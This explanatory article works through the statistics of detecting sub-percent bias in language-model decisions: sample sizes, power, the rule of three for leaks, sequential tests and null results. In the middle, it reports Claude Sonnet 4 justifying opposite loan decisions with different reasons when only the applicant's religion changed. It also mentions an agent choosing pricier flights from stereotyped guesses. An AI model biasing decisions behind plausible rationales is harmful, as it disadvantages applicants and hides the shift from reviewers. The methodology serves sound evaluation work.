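# How many test cases it takes to detect a sub-percent bias in a language model's decisions

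## Why a small bias is invisible in a test and large in use

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to a prompt. Companies are now trying them out on decisions such as which job applicants to shortlist, whom to give credit and which flight to book for a customer. A model may favour one kind of applicant, product or answer over another. Researchers look for such a bias by giving the model a set of test cases and counting how often it makes each decision. A case is one prompt or scenario on which the model makes one decision. The set of cases and the rules for scoring them make up an evaluation.

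A few hundred test cases are enough to reveal a strong preference in a model, but not a preference of a fraction of a percentage point. The model may still go on to make millions of decisions with that small preference.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input, and leaves open whether a given shift is unfair. This definition is enough to calculate how many test cases are needed to detect a bias.

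### The loan example

Suppose a bank asks a model whether to accept each loan application. The model recommends accepting 50.0% of applicants from group A and 50.5% of equally qualified applicants from group B.

The absolute difference between the two acceptance rates is half a percentage point. In relative terms, group B's rate is 1% higher than group A's. Papers often write "a 3% shift" when they mean three percentage points, so it's worth checking which one a paper means. Group A's 50.0% is the baseline rate, which is how often the model makes the decision in the comparison condition. The shift is the true difference between the two rates, which a tester has to estimate from a finite number of cases.

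A baseline near 50% is realistic. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five current models gave yes-or-no decisions on a set of consumer credit files and approved 56%. Half a point is small compared with the shifts researchers have reported. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications and found shifts of 1.5 to 6 points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often. But they calculate that, with a 5% error rate and their assumptions about noise, 1,600 pairs of applications reliably reveal only shifts of about 3 points or more. Half-point shifts could therefore be common in those models without appearing in the results.

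Banks have partly adopted the kind of system described in the example. Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* (2026) reports that AI has helped the bank cut the time for some lending decisions for smaller companies from weeks to minutes. Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process* (2026) reports that an AI agent at the Dutch bank reads mortgage applications and explains possible outcomes, but a human employee makes the final decision. When a person decides, a shift in the model's recommendations affects applicants only to the extent that staff follow those recommendations.

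### One thousand applications

If the tester runs 1,000 applications from group B, the model would accept an average of 500 without the shift and 505 with it.

The actual count will rarely be 505. Another thousand applicants would include a few more strong cases or a few more weak ones, and the count would move accordingly. For $n$ independent yes-or-no decisions with acceptance rate $p$, the standard deviation of the count, its typical distance from the average, is

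$$\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)} = \sqrt{1000 \times 0.505 \times 0.495} \approx 16.$$

The bias adds 5 acceptances, but chance moves the total by about 16 either way. In more than a third of such batches, the model would accept fewer than 500 applicants from the group it favours.

Testers usually work with rates, so they divide the 16 by the 1,000 cases to get the standard error of the acceptance rate, about 1.6 percentage points. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to the finite sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general formula for yes-or-no scores, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The tester also needs group A's rate, which has its own error. With 1,000 separate applications from each group, the two errors combine into a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference, more than four times the half-point difference the tester is trying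 to detect.

The groups will nearly always differ somewhat, so the tester needs a rule for when to call a difference real. The usual rule sets a significance level, the accepted chance of reporting a shift when there is none, usually at 5%. In a two-sided test, which allows for a shift in either direction, the tester then reports a shift only if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Here that is 4.4 points, almost nine times the true shift.

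Power is the chance that a test gives a statistically significant result when a shift of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For the half-point shift and 1,000 applications per group, power is about 5.6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate when there is no bias. Roughly one in four of those significant results would wrongly show group A as the favoured group.

The test has 80% power to detect a shift of about 6.3 points. This is its minimum detectable effect, the smallest shift that a test of a given size detects with the stated power. A model with a much smaller bias will probably get the same result as an unbiased one, "no significant difference". Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, says more generally that with few questions, "small differences will likely go undetected".

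In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 points less often than applicants with White names, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. The minimum detectable effect was 0.467 points, partly because the audit showed the models identical applications under different names. Vohra and Ravikiran report finding no bias at that sensitivity but say they cannot exclude smaller effects. The half-point shift in the loan example is only slightly larger than the minimum their test could detect.

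### Ten million applications

If the bank uses the same model to decide on 10 million applications from group B, the shift adds 50,000 acceptances, while chance moves the total by about 1,600.

| Applications from group B | Acceptances added by the shift | Typical chance variation | Shift divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 16 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 158 | 3.2 |
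| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 32 |

The two middle columns grow at different speeds. Each application adds 0.005 of an acceptance to the effect of the bias, always in the same direction, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Chance deviations go both ways and partly cancel. For example, an unusually strong run of applicants in March can offset a weak one in January. For independent decisions, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) adds up. One decision at a 50% rate has a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of half an acceptance. A hundred decisions have a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, whereas adding the standard deviations would give 50. Chance variation therefore grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. Going from 1,000 applications to 10 million multiplies the effect of the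 bias by 10,000 and the effect of chance by 100.

With these numbers, the shift caused by the bias equals the chance variation at 10,000 applications. A dependable test needs far more, about 157,000 applications from each group, because the tester must also estimate group A's rate and wants to detect the bias in 80% of attempts rather than about half. At 10 million decisions, uncertainty about the baseline hardly matters. Even if the bank had to estimate group A's rate from another 10 million decisions, the chance variation in the comparison would rise only to about 2,200 acceptances, against a shift of 50,000.

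Ten million decisions is on the scale of the whole US mortgage market, where lenders received 13.5 million applications in 2025 (National Community Reinvestment Coalition, 2026). No single bank receives that many in a year, so a model would make 10 million decisions about one group only if many lenders used it, if it were used for a long time, or if it worked in a business with more and smaller decisions than mortgages. Personal AI agents make many small decisions of this kind. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, give the example of a travel agent that picks a two-stop flight over a direct one because of a stereotyped guess about what the customer would pay. They argue that each such choice can be reasonable on its own, but the choices together can still leave groups with different outcomes.

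The bank's records would eventually contain enough cases to detect a half-point gap between the two groups. But the groups in the example are equally qualified, and real applicants from two groups seldom are. A gap in the records could therefore come from the model or from a slight difference in income between the groups, and a larger sample would not show which. A test in which the tester controls the applications avoids that ambiguity, but it has far fewer of them.

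### A shift and a forbidden event

So far the tester has been looking for a change in how often the model makes a routine decision, such as accepting an applicant from group B. The decision itself is normal, and only the rate is wrong. Other faults should never occur at all, such as copying one customer's account number into a letter to another customer. A single clear instance is enough to show that such a fault exists.

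A tester needs far more cases to detect a small shift in a decision rate than to detect a rare failure, even when the percentages look alike. Suppose the model leaks an account number in 0.5% of its replies. A run of 1,000 cases would contain five leaks on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is above 99%. The same number of cases would give almost no information about whether the model's acceptance rate had moved from 50.0% to 50.5%. Both problems affect about 5 cases in 1,000. Any leak is evidence of a fault because there should be none, but 5 extra acceptances are well within the chance variation around the expected 500.

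Forbidden events, such as leaks, are hard to test for because people want assurance about very low rates. A leak that occurs in one reply out of 100,000 would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 replies, but it would happen about 100 times in 10 million. A test with no leaks therefore sets an upper limit on the rate but cannot show that it is zero.

A human reviewer who reads outputs one at a time can catch a leaked account number but will probably miss a shift in the model's decisions, because each biased decision comes with acceptable reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues print two replies from Claude Sonnet 4 to loan applications that differ only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, the debt-to-income ratio is an insurmountable problem; in the approval, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighs the same ratio. Neither reply mentions religion, so a reviewer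 who saw only one of them would have little reason to object.

### The population behind the cases

The tester has 1,000 applications per group and wants to make a claim about millions that nobody has written yet. All of these calculations rely on Miller's assumption that the test cases were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of hypothetical cases, which Anthropic calls a "question universe". The standard error measures how far the result would typically move if the tester drew a new set of the same size. The result has a standard error even if the model always gives the same answer to the same application, because the choice of applications is random.

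A tester may choose not to make the assumption and report only on the cases tested. *New Report* (2026), an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on a test's fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals because they include the uncertainty from selecting the questions. In NIST's analysis of a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the set but not on the wider population. The wider population matters to the bank because its future customers are not in the test.

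The formulas also require the cases to be independent, meaning that once the overall rate is known, the result on one case gives no information about the result on another. A thousand unrelated applicants are close to independent, but ten copies of one application under ten surnames are not. If the model accepts the first copy, it will very likely accept the others, so the ten together give little more information about the acceptance rate than one. Counting them as ten independent cases makes the calculated standard error too small. In the live system, if a recession weakens many applications at once, acceptances rise and fall together, and their total varies more than the square-root rule predicts.

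Actual test sets satisfy these conditions only in part. Vohra and Ravikiran tested 480 credit files, made from 12 basic profiles under 40 names each, and they warn that conclusions about other profiles rest on few examples. Arcuschin and colleagues generated synthetic loan applications from a public dataset. In such cases, the population sampled consists of applications made the same way, and the standard error doesn't measure how closely they resemble the applications a particular bank receives.

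## How many independent cases a given shift requires

The loan example's figure of about 157,000 applications from each group comes from a formula that uses the significance level, the power, the size of the shift and the variance of a single decision. The formula holds only for independent cases, so a tester whose prompts share a template or a source needs more prompts.

### Deriving the formula

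In the simplest case, the tester already knows that group A's acceptance rate is exactly 50% and has to measure only group B's. The tester runs $n$ applications from group B and reports a shift if the measured rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, the usual threshold for a 5% significance level.

A true shift of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be too small for a reliable test. The measured rate scatters around the true rate, so it would land beyond the threshold about half the time, and power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true rate has to lie further out. Averages of many independent cases closely follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true shift $\delta$ must therefore exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors (SE):

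$$\delta = 1.96\,\text{SE} + 0.84\,\text{SE} = 2.80\,\text{SE}$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ is the variance of one case. Squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

Miller derives the same formula in an appendix. The formula leaves out the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which is about one in a million at this power.

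For a yes-or-no decision at a 50% rate, $V$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The shift, written as a fraction, is 0.005, so $n$ = 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.005², or about 78,500 applications. At that size the standard error is 0.18 points, and the tester reports a shift towards group B if the measured rate exceeds 50.35%. With a true rate of 50.5%, four in five tests will measure a rate above that threshold.

A tester rarely knows the comparison rate in advance, but sometimes the design fixes it. If people must choose between two options and have no preference, the expected split is 50–50. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains power with an example in which people are asked which of two dialogue systems they prefer, and 65% of the population prefers system B. A sample of 100 people has more than 80% power to detect the preference, and a sample of 25 has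 about 30%. The formula gives 87 people for 80% power, which is consistent with those figures. A half-point departure from an even split is 30 times smaller than the 15 points in this example, so detecting it takes 900 times as many people, which again gives about 78,500.

### Measuring both groups

In the loan test, the tester has to measure group A's rate as well, so $V$ is the sum of the two groups' variances:

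$$V = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)$$

At 50.0% and 50.5% this comes to almost exactly 0.5, and $n$ rises to about 157,000 per group. The whole test takes 314,000 applications, four times as many as the test against a known rate, because doubling the variance doubles the number per group and there are two groups. A tester who shows the model the same application in two versions can often use far fewer, because much of the noise then cancels.

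Published sample-size formulas write the variance in different ways. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, use twice the common variance when comparing two group averages. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* adds the two groups' variances, which gives the same result when they are equal. But *The experimental design of postmortem studies* prints a formula for two independent averages with a single variance term, and a reader who puts one group's variance into it will get half the required number per group.

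The simple formula is accurate enough for planning. For detecting a difference between 10% and 5% with 90% power, it gives 578 cases per group, while the trial-planning software described in *artbin* gives 582.

### Halving the shift quadruples the number

The number of cases required is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many cases. Detecting a shift of 0.1 percentage points, one-fifth of the shift in the loan example, requires 25 times as many applications, or about 1.96 million when comparing against a known 50% rate and 3.9 million per group when comparing two groups.

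Often the number of cases is fixed, because someone else built the test or the budget allows no more. The tester can then turn the formula round to find the minimum detectable effect:

$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

With 10,000 applications per group and a baseline near 50%, the smallest shift the test detects with 80% power is 2.0 points. With 100,000 it is 0.63 points, and with a million it is 0.20. Miller suggests doing this calculation before running an evaluation, to decide whether it is worth running.

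When a test is too small for the true shift, its significant results are also misleading. With 1,000 applications per group, every significant result would either get the direction of the half-point shift wrong or overstate its size by a factor of almost nine or more. Card and colleagues warn that these exaggerated findings can distort a literature if researchers publish only significant results.

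The tester has to choose which shift to enter in the formula. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends the smallest difference that would change a decision, written down before any results arrive. A bank with 10 million applications from group B might consider 50,000 extra acceptances serious and 10,000 tolerable. It would then plan for a shift of half a percentage point. Planning to detect 10,000 extra acceptances, a shift of a tenth of a point, would require 25 times as many cases.

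### The effect of the baseline rate

The variance of a yes-or-no decision, $p(1-p)$, is largest when the probability of a yes, $p$, is 50%, and shrinks as $p$ approaches 0% or 100%. A shift of a given number of points is therefore easier to detect when a yes is rare or nearly universal. If the model accepts 1.0% of group A and 1.5% of group B, the tester needs only about 7,700 applications per group to detect the difference.

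In a batch of 7,700 applications, a shift of half a percentage point adds about 39 acceptances at any baseline acceptance rate. With a 1% baseline, the model accepts about 77 applicants from group A, and that count varies by about 9 by chance. With a 50% baseline, the count varies by about 44, which is enough to hide the 39 extra acceptances.

The table gives the number of cases per group for upward shifts from four baselines.

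| Baseline rate | Shift of 1 point | Shift of 0.5 points | Shift of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39,200 | 157,000 | 3,920,000 |
| 10% | 14,700 | 57,800 | 1,420,000 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 7,700 | 163,000 |
| 0.1% | 930 | 2,200 | 23,500 |

The smallest numbers in the table are the least trustworthy. With a baseline of 0.1%, 930 cases from group A would contain about one acceptance on average, and a count that low doesn't follow the normal distribution. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), on detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, also reports that the textbook formula was unreliable at the small sample sizes it prescribed. The paper recommends simulating the planned test instead. In the method Card and colleagues describe, the tester assumes a rate for each group, generates thousands of artificial data sets with those rates and runs the planned test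 on each. The power is the share of data sets in which the test finds the shift.

Some replies will contain no usable decision, for example because the model declines to answer. Hickey and colleagues divide the required number of cases by the share they expect to keep. If 2% of replies are unusable, a requirement of 157,000 cases rises to about 160,000. This correction assumes unusable replies occur at random. If the model declines more often for one group, those refusals may themselves be part of the bias.

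### Absolute and relative differences

A report that a model favours one group by "half a percent" gives too little information to plan a test. In the loan example, the phrase could mean half a percentage point, from 50.0% to 50.5%, or half a percent of the baseline, from 50.0% to 50.25%. Detecting the first shift takes 157,000 applications per group, and detecting the second takes 628,000.

The absolute and relative readings differ much more at low baselines. From a baseline of 1%, an absolute increase of half a percentage point raises the rate to 1.5%, and detecting it requires 7,700 cases per group. A relative increase of half a percent raises the rate to 1.005%, and detecting it requires about 62 million cases per group.

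When a decision is rarer, a shift of a fixed number of percentage points takes fewer cases to detect, but a fixed relative change takes more. A tester needs about 2,300 cases per group to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, and about 23,500 to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Even careful authors switch between relative and absolute percentages. In Hickey and colleagues' first worked example, a "5%" reduction in blood pressure is relative: 7 units off a baseline of 140. In their second, an "effect size of 5%" is absolute, a fall in deaths from 25% to 20%, and the trial's planners calculated that they needed 1,464 patients per group for 90% power. A relative reduction of 5% would lower deaths only to 23.75%, and the formula would give about 24,800 patients per group.

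Arcuschin and colleagues compare an absolute difference with a relative one when they describe the shifts of 2 to 5 percentage points in their models as smaller than the 50% gap in callbacks that an earlier study found between job applicants with White and Black names. If employers call back 6% of one group and 9% of the other, the relative gap is 50%, but the absolute gap is 3 percentage points, which is within the range of the models' shifts.

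### Miller's 969 questions

Miller's worked example needs far fewer cases than the loan test. He compares two models on the same questions and wants to detect a difference of 3 points, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. He takes the variance to be 1/9, which gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 1/9}{0.03^2} \approx 969.$$

He concludes from this that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. That is reasonable for differences of a few points, but a half-point difference is one-sixth the size of a three-point one and takes 36 times as many questions, about 34,900.

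Even 34,900 is less than a quarter of the 157,000 in the loan example, because Miller's variance is less than a quarter of 0.5. He assumes the tester can read off the model's probability of answering each question correctly, which varies less than a yes-or-no result. He also assumes questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, so part of the noise cancels when the tester compares the models question by question.

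The figure of 1/9 appears to be a slip. Miller assumes that each model's scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is then

$$\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} - 2 \times 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

With 1/12 instead of 1/9, detecting the 3-point difference takes 727 questions, and detecting the half-point difference takes about 26,200. A correlation of one third would give Miller's 1/9. His recommendation of roughly 1,000 questions still holds, since real models may well agree less than he assumed.

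### Stricter standards

With 80% power, a tester misses a real shift of the planned size in one test out of five. A bank or regulator may find that too often, or may want a false alarm rate below 5%. Either requirement raises the factor of 7.85, because 90% power changes the 0.84 to 1.28 and a 1% significance level changes the 1.96 to 2.58. The last column applies each factor to the loan example.

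| Significance level | Power | Factor | Applications per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 7.85 | 157,000 |
| 5% | 90% | 10.51 | 210,000 |
| 5% | 95% | 12.99 | 260,000 |
| 1% | 80% | 11.68 | 234,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 14.88 | 298,000 |
| 1% | 95% | 17.81 | 356,000 |

Going from the first row to the last, which cuts missed shifts from 20% to 5% and false alarms from 5% to 1%, requires 2.3 times as many cases, whereas detecting a shift half the size at the same error rates requires four times as many.

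A tester who looks for many biases at once has to use a stricter significance level, because a 5% level would produce about five false alarms among 100 attributes that have no effect. Arcuschin and colleagues tested between 30 and 190 attributes per model and divided the 5% among them, leaving roughly 0.03% to 0.16% for each. They calculated that with 1,600 pairs of applications, tightening the level from 5% to 0.1% raises the minimum detectable effect from 3.1 to 4.6 points. In the loan example, a 0.1% level would raise the number of applications needed per group to about 341,000.

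### Looking at the results early

With hundreds of thousands of cases to run, a tester will want to check the results during the run and stop once the difference is significant. Under the ordinary threshold, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. An unbiased model has a 5% chance of triggering one in a single check, and about a 14% chance over five evenly spaced checks. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reports that continuous checking can more than double the false-alarm rate within 10,000 samples, and that a tester who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no real difference. A sequential test sets stricter thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate at 5% across all the checks, while still letting the tester stop early if the evidence is strong.

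In a group sequential test, the most common kind, the tester fixes the number of checks in advance. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every check, which for five checks is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming version starts with a very high threshold and lowers it almost to 1.96 by the last check.

To keep 80% power for the half-point shift, a Pocock test with five checks needs a maximum of about 193,000 applications per group, 23% more than the fixed test. If the true shift is one point, the test has almost a two-in-three chance of stopping at the first check, after 38,600 applications per group. If the shift is half a point, the test uses about 125,000 per group on average, a fifth fewer than the fixed test. If there is no shift, it nearly always runs to the maximum. A tester can shorten some of those runs with a futility rule, which ends the test when a significant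 result has become very unlikely.

Reported savings from stopping early vary with the task. Arcuschin and colleagues combined O'Brien–Fleming thresholds with a futility rule and saved about a third of their model calls. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, applied a group sequential test to about 2,000 online experiments at Meta. The average experiment took 8 days instead of a fixed 14, although the longest could now take 17. They accepted a 10% false-alarm rate, which makes it easier to stop early than a 5% rate would. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, cut the work of scoring image-and-text models by 80%, but they stopped once the score was accurate to within 2.5 points either way, which is too imprecise for detecting a half-point shift. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, likewise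 finds that the savings depend on how hard the comparison is.

Testers who can't commit to a schedule of checks can use "anytime-valid" tests, which let them check the results after every case and stop whenever they like. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation in which respondents chose between two profiles at random, so there was no effect to find. The simulated tester checked after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while the anytime-valid test's false alarm rate stayed below 5%. This freedom usually reduces power. Perini and colleagues argue that such tests are too cautious for anyone with a deadline, because they reserve part of the permitted error for checks that will never happen. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, propose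 a way to recover most of the lost power. At each step, the tester calculates how likely the planned fixed-size test is to end in a significant result, and stops once that probability is high enough.

Early stopping also tends to make the estimate of the shift too high, because a test that ends when the measured difference is large will often have ended when chance was exaggerating that difference. Perini and colleagues recommend correcting for this before using the estimate. In the loan example, the bank would otherwise overestimate how many of its 10 million decisions the bias had changed.

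## What it takes to show that a bias is absent

A bank about to deploy the model wants evidence that the bias is absent, but a test can show only that a rate or a difference is below some limit. For an event that should never happen, such as leaking an account number, a few thousand cases without a leak are enough to set a useful limit. Setting a limit of the same size on a shift in an ordinary decision, such as whether to accept an applicant, can take millions of cases.

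### The rule of three

Suppose the model leaks an account number in a fraction $p$ of its replies. One reply is clean with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent replies are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the leak rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

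$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ clean cases, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks in 10 million replies at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

The approximation $3/n$ is good at these sample sizes. For 500 cases it gives 0.6%, and the exact limit is 0.597%. It is less accurate for small samples. For 10 cases it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 25.9%. In a published comment on the rule, Browne proposed using $3/(n+1.7)$ for small samples, which gives 25.6% for 10 cases.

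The limit assumes independent cases and a checker that catches every leak. If many prompts share a template, the true limit is higher. If the checker misses half the leaks, the limit doubles to $6/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, advises reviewers to check how thorough a study's search for harm was before trusting a count of zero.

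To plan a test, the tester can use the rule in reverse to find how many cases are needed. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean cases, a figure Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests that try to provoke harmful output. For 90% confidence the 3 in the formula becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact formula to a simulated robot and finds that 45 clean runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

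### When the test finds one or two events

A model can be well within the limit and still leak during a test. If it leaks in 0.05% of replies, half the permitted 0.1%, it has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 replies without a leak. For an 80% chance, its leak rate would have to be about 0.0074%, or one reply in 13,400.

If one leak turns up in $n$ replies, the upper limit on the leak rate is about $4.7/n$, the rate at which there would have been a 5% chance of seeing one leak or none. After two leaks, the limit is about $6.3/n$. In a test of 3,000 replies, these limits are 0.16% and 0.21%. To get the upper limit down to 0.1%, a tester needs about 4,740 replies if one of them contains a leak and about 6,300 if two do.

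*CORE-RL* suggests adding cases when early results leave certification within reach. But extending a test after a failure makes a biased model more likely to pass. Suppose the tester plans 2,995 replies and passes the model if none contains a leak. If exactly one does, the tester continues to 4,742 replies and passes the model if there are no more leaks. A model that leaks at exactly 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester can avoid this by choosing a larger sample in advance and allowing some leaks. With about 19,400 replies and up to 12 leaks allowed, a model that leaks at 0.1% passes 5% of the time and one that leaks at 0.05% passes about 80% of the time.

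For zero events, software often prints a higher limit of about $3.7/n$, which is 0.12% for 3,000 clean cases. An ordinary 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but a rate can't be below zero, so after a clean run only the upper end can be wrong. The printed interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains in the manual for the statistics program Prism.

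The usual formula for the standard error fails when no events are observed. The measured rate is zero, so the standard error is also zero, and the interval has zero width, implying certainty after even ten cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn about this problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation). In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for yes-or-no data, or a Bayesian interval.

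### Medical origins

Doctors faced this problem long before language models existed. A drug-safety review, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975 and says its origin is unknown. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in 1983 with "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

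Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example about a contrast agent used by radiologists, which causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had a reaction, but that doesn't show the new agent is safer. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on its risk, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. If the two agents were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

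Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

When a side effect first appears after a drug goes on sale, drug regulators now also advise companies to use $3/n$ to estimate its frequency from the trials in which nobody had it. According to the drug-safety review, this can make a side effect look more common than it is, because $3/n$ is the highest plausible rate rather than a best estimate.

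*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's overestimates of risk compound when analysts combine probabilities. For example, if a tester checks 3,000 replies for ten kinds of leak and finds none, adding the ten limits of 0.1% would give 1%. But the tester found no leak of any kind in the 3,000 replies, so the limit for all ten together is also 0.1%.

### The Bayesian reading

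A 95% confidence limit means that a model with a rate above the limit would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. To work out the probability that the rate is below the limit, which need not be 95%, the tester also needs a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test.

Jovanovic and Levy worked out this version in 1997. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, then after $n$ clean cases there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about $3/(n+1)$, which is almost the same as before. They also considered priors that favour low rates, which give a bound of $3/(n+b)$, where $b$ is at least 1. A prior with $b$ = 1,001 has the same effect as 1,000 extra clean cases.

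Winkler and colleagues object that testers can't avoid judgement by picking a neutral prior, because the standard ones disagree when there are no events. The Jeffreys prior gives a limit of about $1.9/n$ instead of $3/n$. The flat prior also puts half its probability on rates above 50%, although nobody believes such rates are that likely for a contrast agent.

They prefer to use what people already know. For the new agent, they chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, their upper limit on the risk was 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Most of that improvement came from the prior, so someone who doubts that the new agent resembles the old one has little reason to accept the 0.11% limit. A bank that relied on an earlier model's clean record would face the same objection.

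The paper's warning against using the limit as an estimate is easier to accept. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 negative results. The higher a test's false-positive rate, the less likely a positive result is to mean illness. If the doctors had used the rule's cautiously high upper limit as that rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. With the average rate from the paper's Bayesian analysis, it was 5.3%.

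Kaur uses Bayesian reasoning to measure how much a test run with no harmful replies should change a tester's mind. After 520 prompts with no harmful replies, the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise almost 14-fold. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise only 1.3-fold, because both rates would usually produce few or no harmful replies in 520 prompts.

### Bounding an event and bounding a shift

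The rule of three doesn't help with the loan example, because the model accepts about half the applicants. The rule applies only when the event being counted never occurs in the sample.

The table compares how many clean cases it takes to put an upper limit on the rate of a forbidden event with how many cases it takes to detect a shift of the same size from a 50% baseline.

| Size of the event rate or shift | Clean cases to limit the event | Cases per group to detect the shift |
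|---|---|---|
| 1% or 1 point | 299 | 39,200 |
| 0.5% or 0.5 points | 598 | 157,000 |
| 0.1% or 0.1 points | 2,995 | 3,920,000 |
| 0.01% or 0.01 points | 29,956 | 392,000,000 |

The gap widens towards the bottom of the table because a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many clean cases, while a shift ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases.

The comparison makes testing for the forbidden event look slightly easier than it is, because a good model could still fail a test with the number of cases in the middle column. A model that leaks at half the permitted rate has about an 80% chance of passing the larger leak test described above, which takes 19,400 cases. Detecting a 0.1-point shift still takes about 200 times that many cases in each group.

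Even when a harmful behaviour is rare, showing that one model's harm rate is below a limit is a different task from detecting a difference between two models. Kaur calls them "different standards". Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses, but detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate takes about 4,670 prompts per model.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no bias"

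With 1,000 applications per group, a test of the biased model in the loan example gives a non-significant result 94.4% of the time, compared with 95% for an unbiased model. A non-significant result is therefore almost no evidence that the shift is absent. Even if the two groups had identical acceptance rates in the test, the 95% interval would include shifts of up to 4.4 points in either direction.

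A finding of "no significant difference" is much stronger evidence that a bias is absent when it comes from a large test. With 157,000 applications per group, the biased model gets a non-significant result only 20% of the time, compared with 95% for the unbiased one. A reader who sees only the phrase "no significant difference" can't tell whether the test was large or small.

Many published comparisons of language models leave this question open. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. In the older group of 1,398 comparisons, about 27% showed a significant difference in accuracy, 5% showed that any difference was smaller than 2 points, and about 69% showed neither. In the newer group of 309, compression changed the models less, but about 78% of comparisons showed neither.

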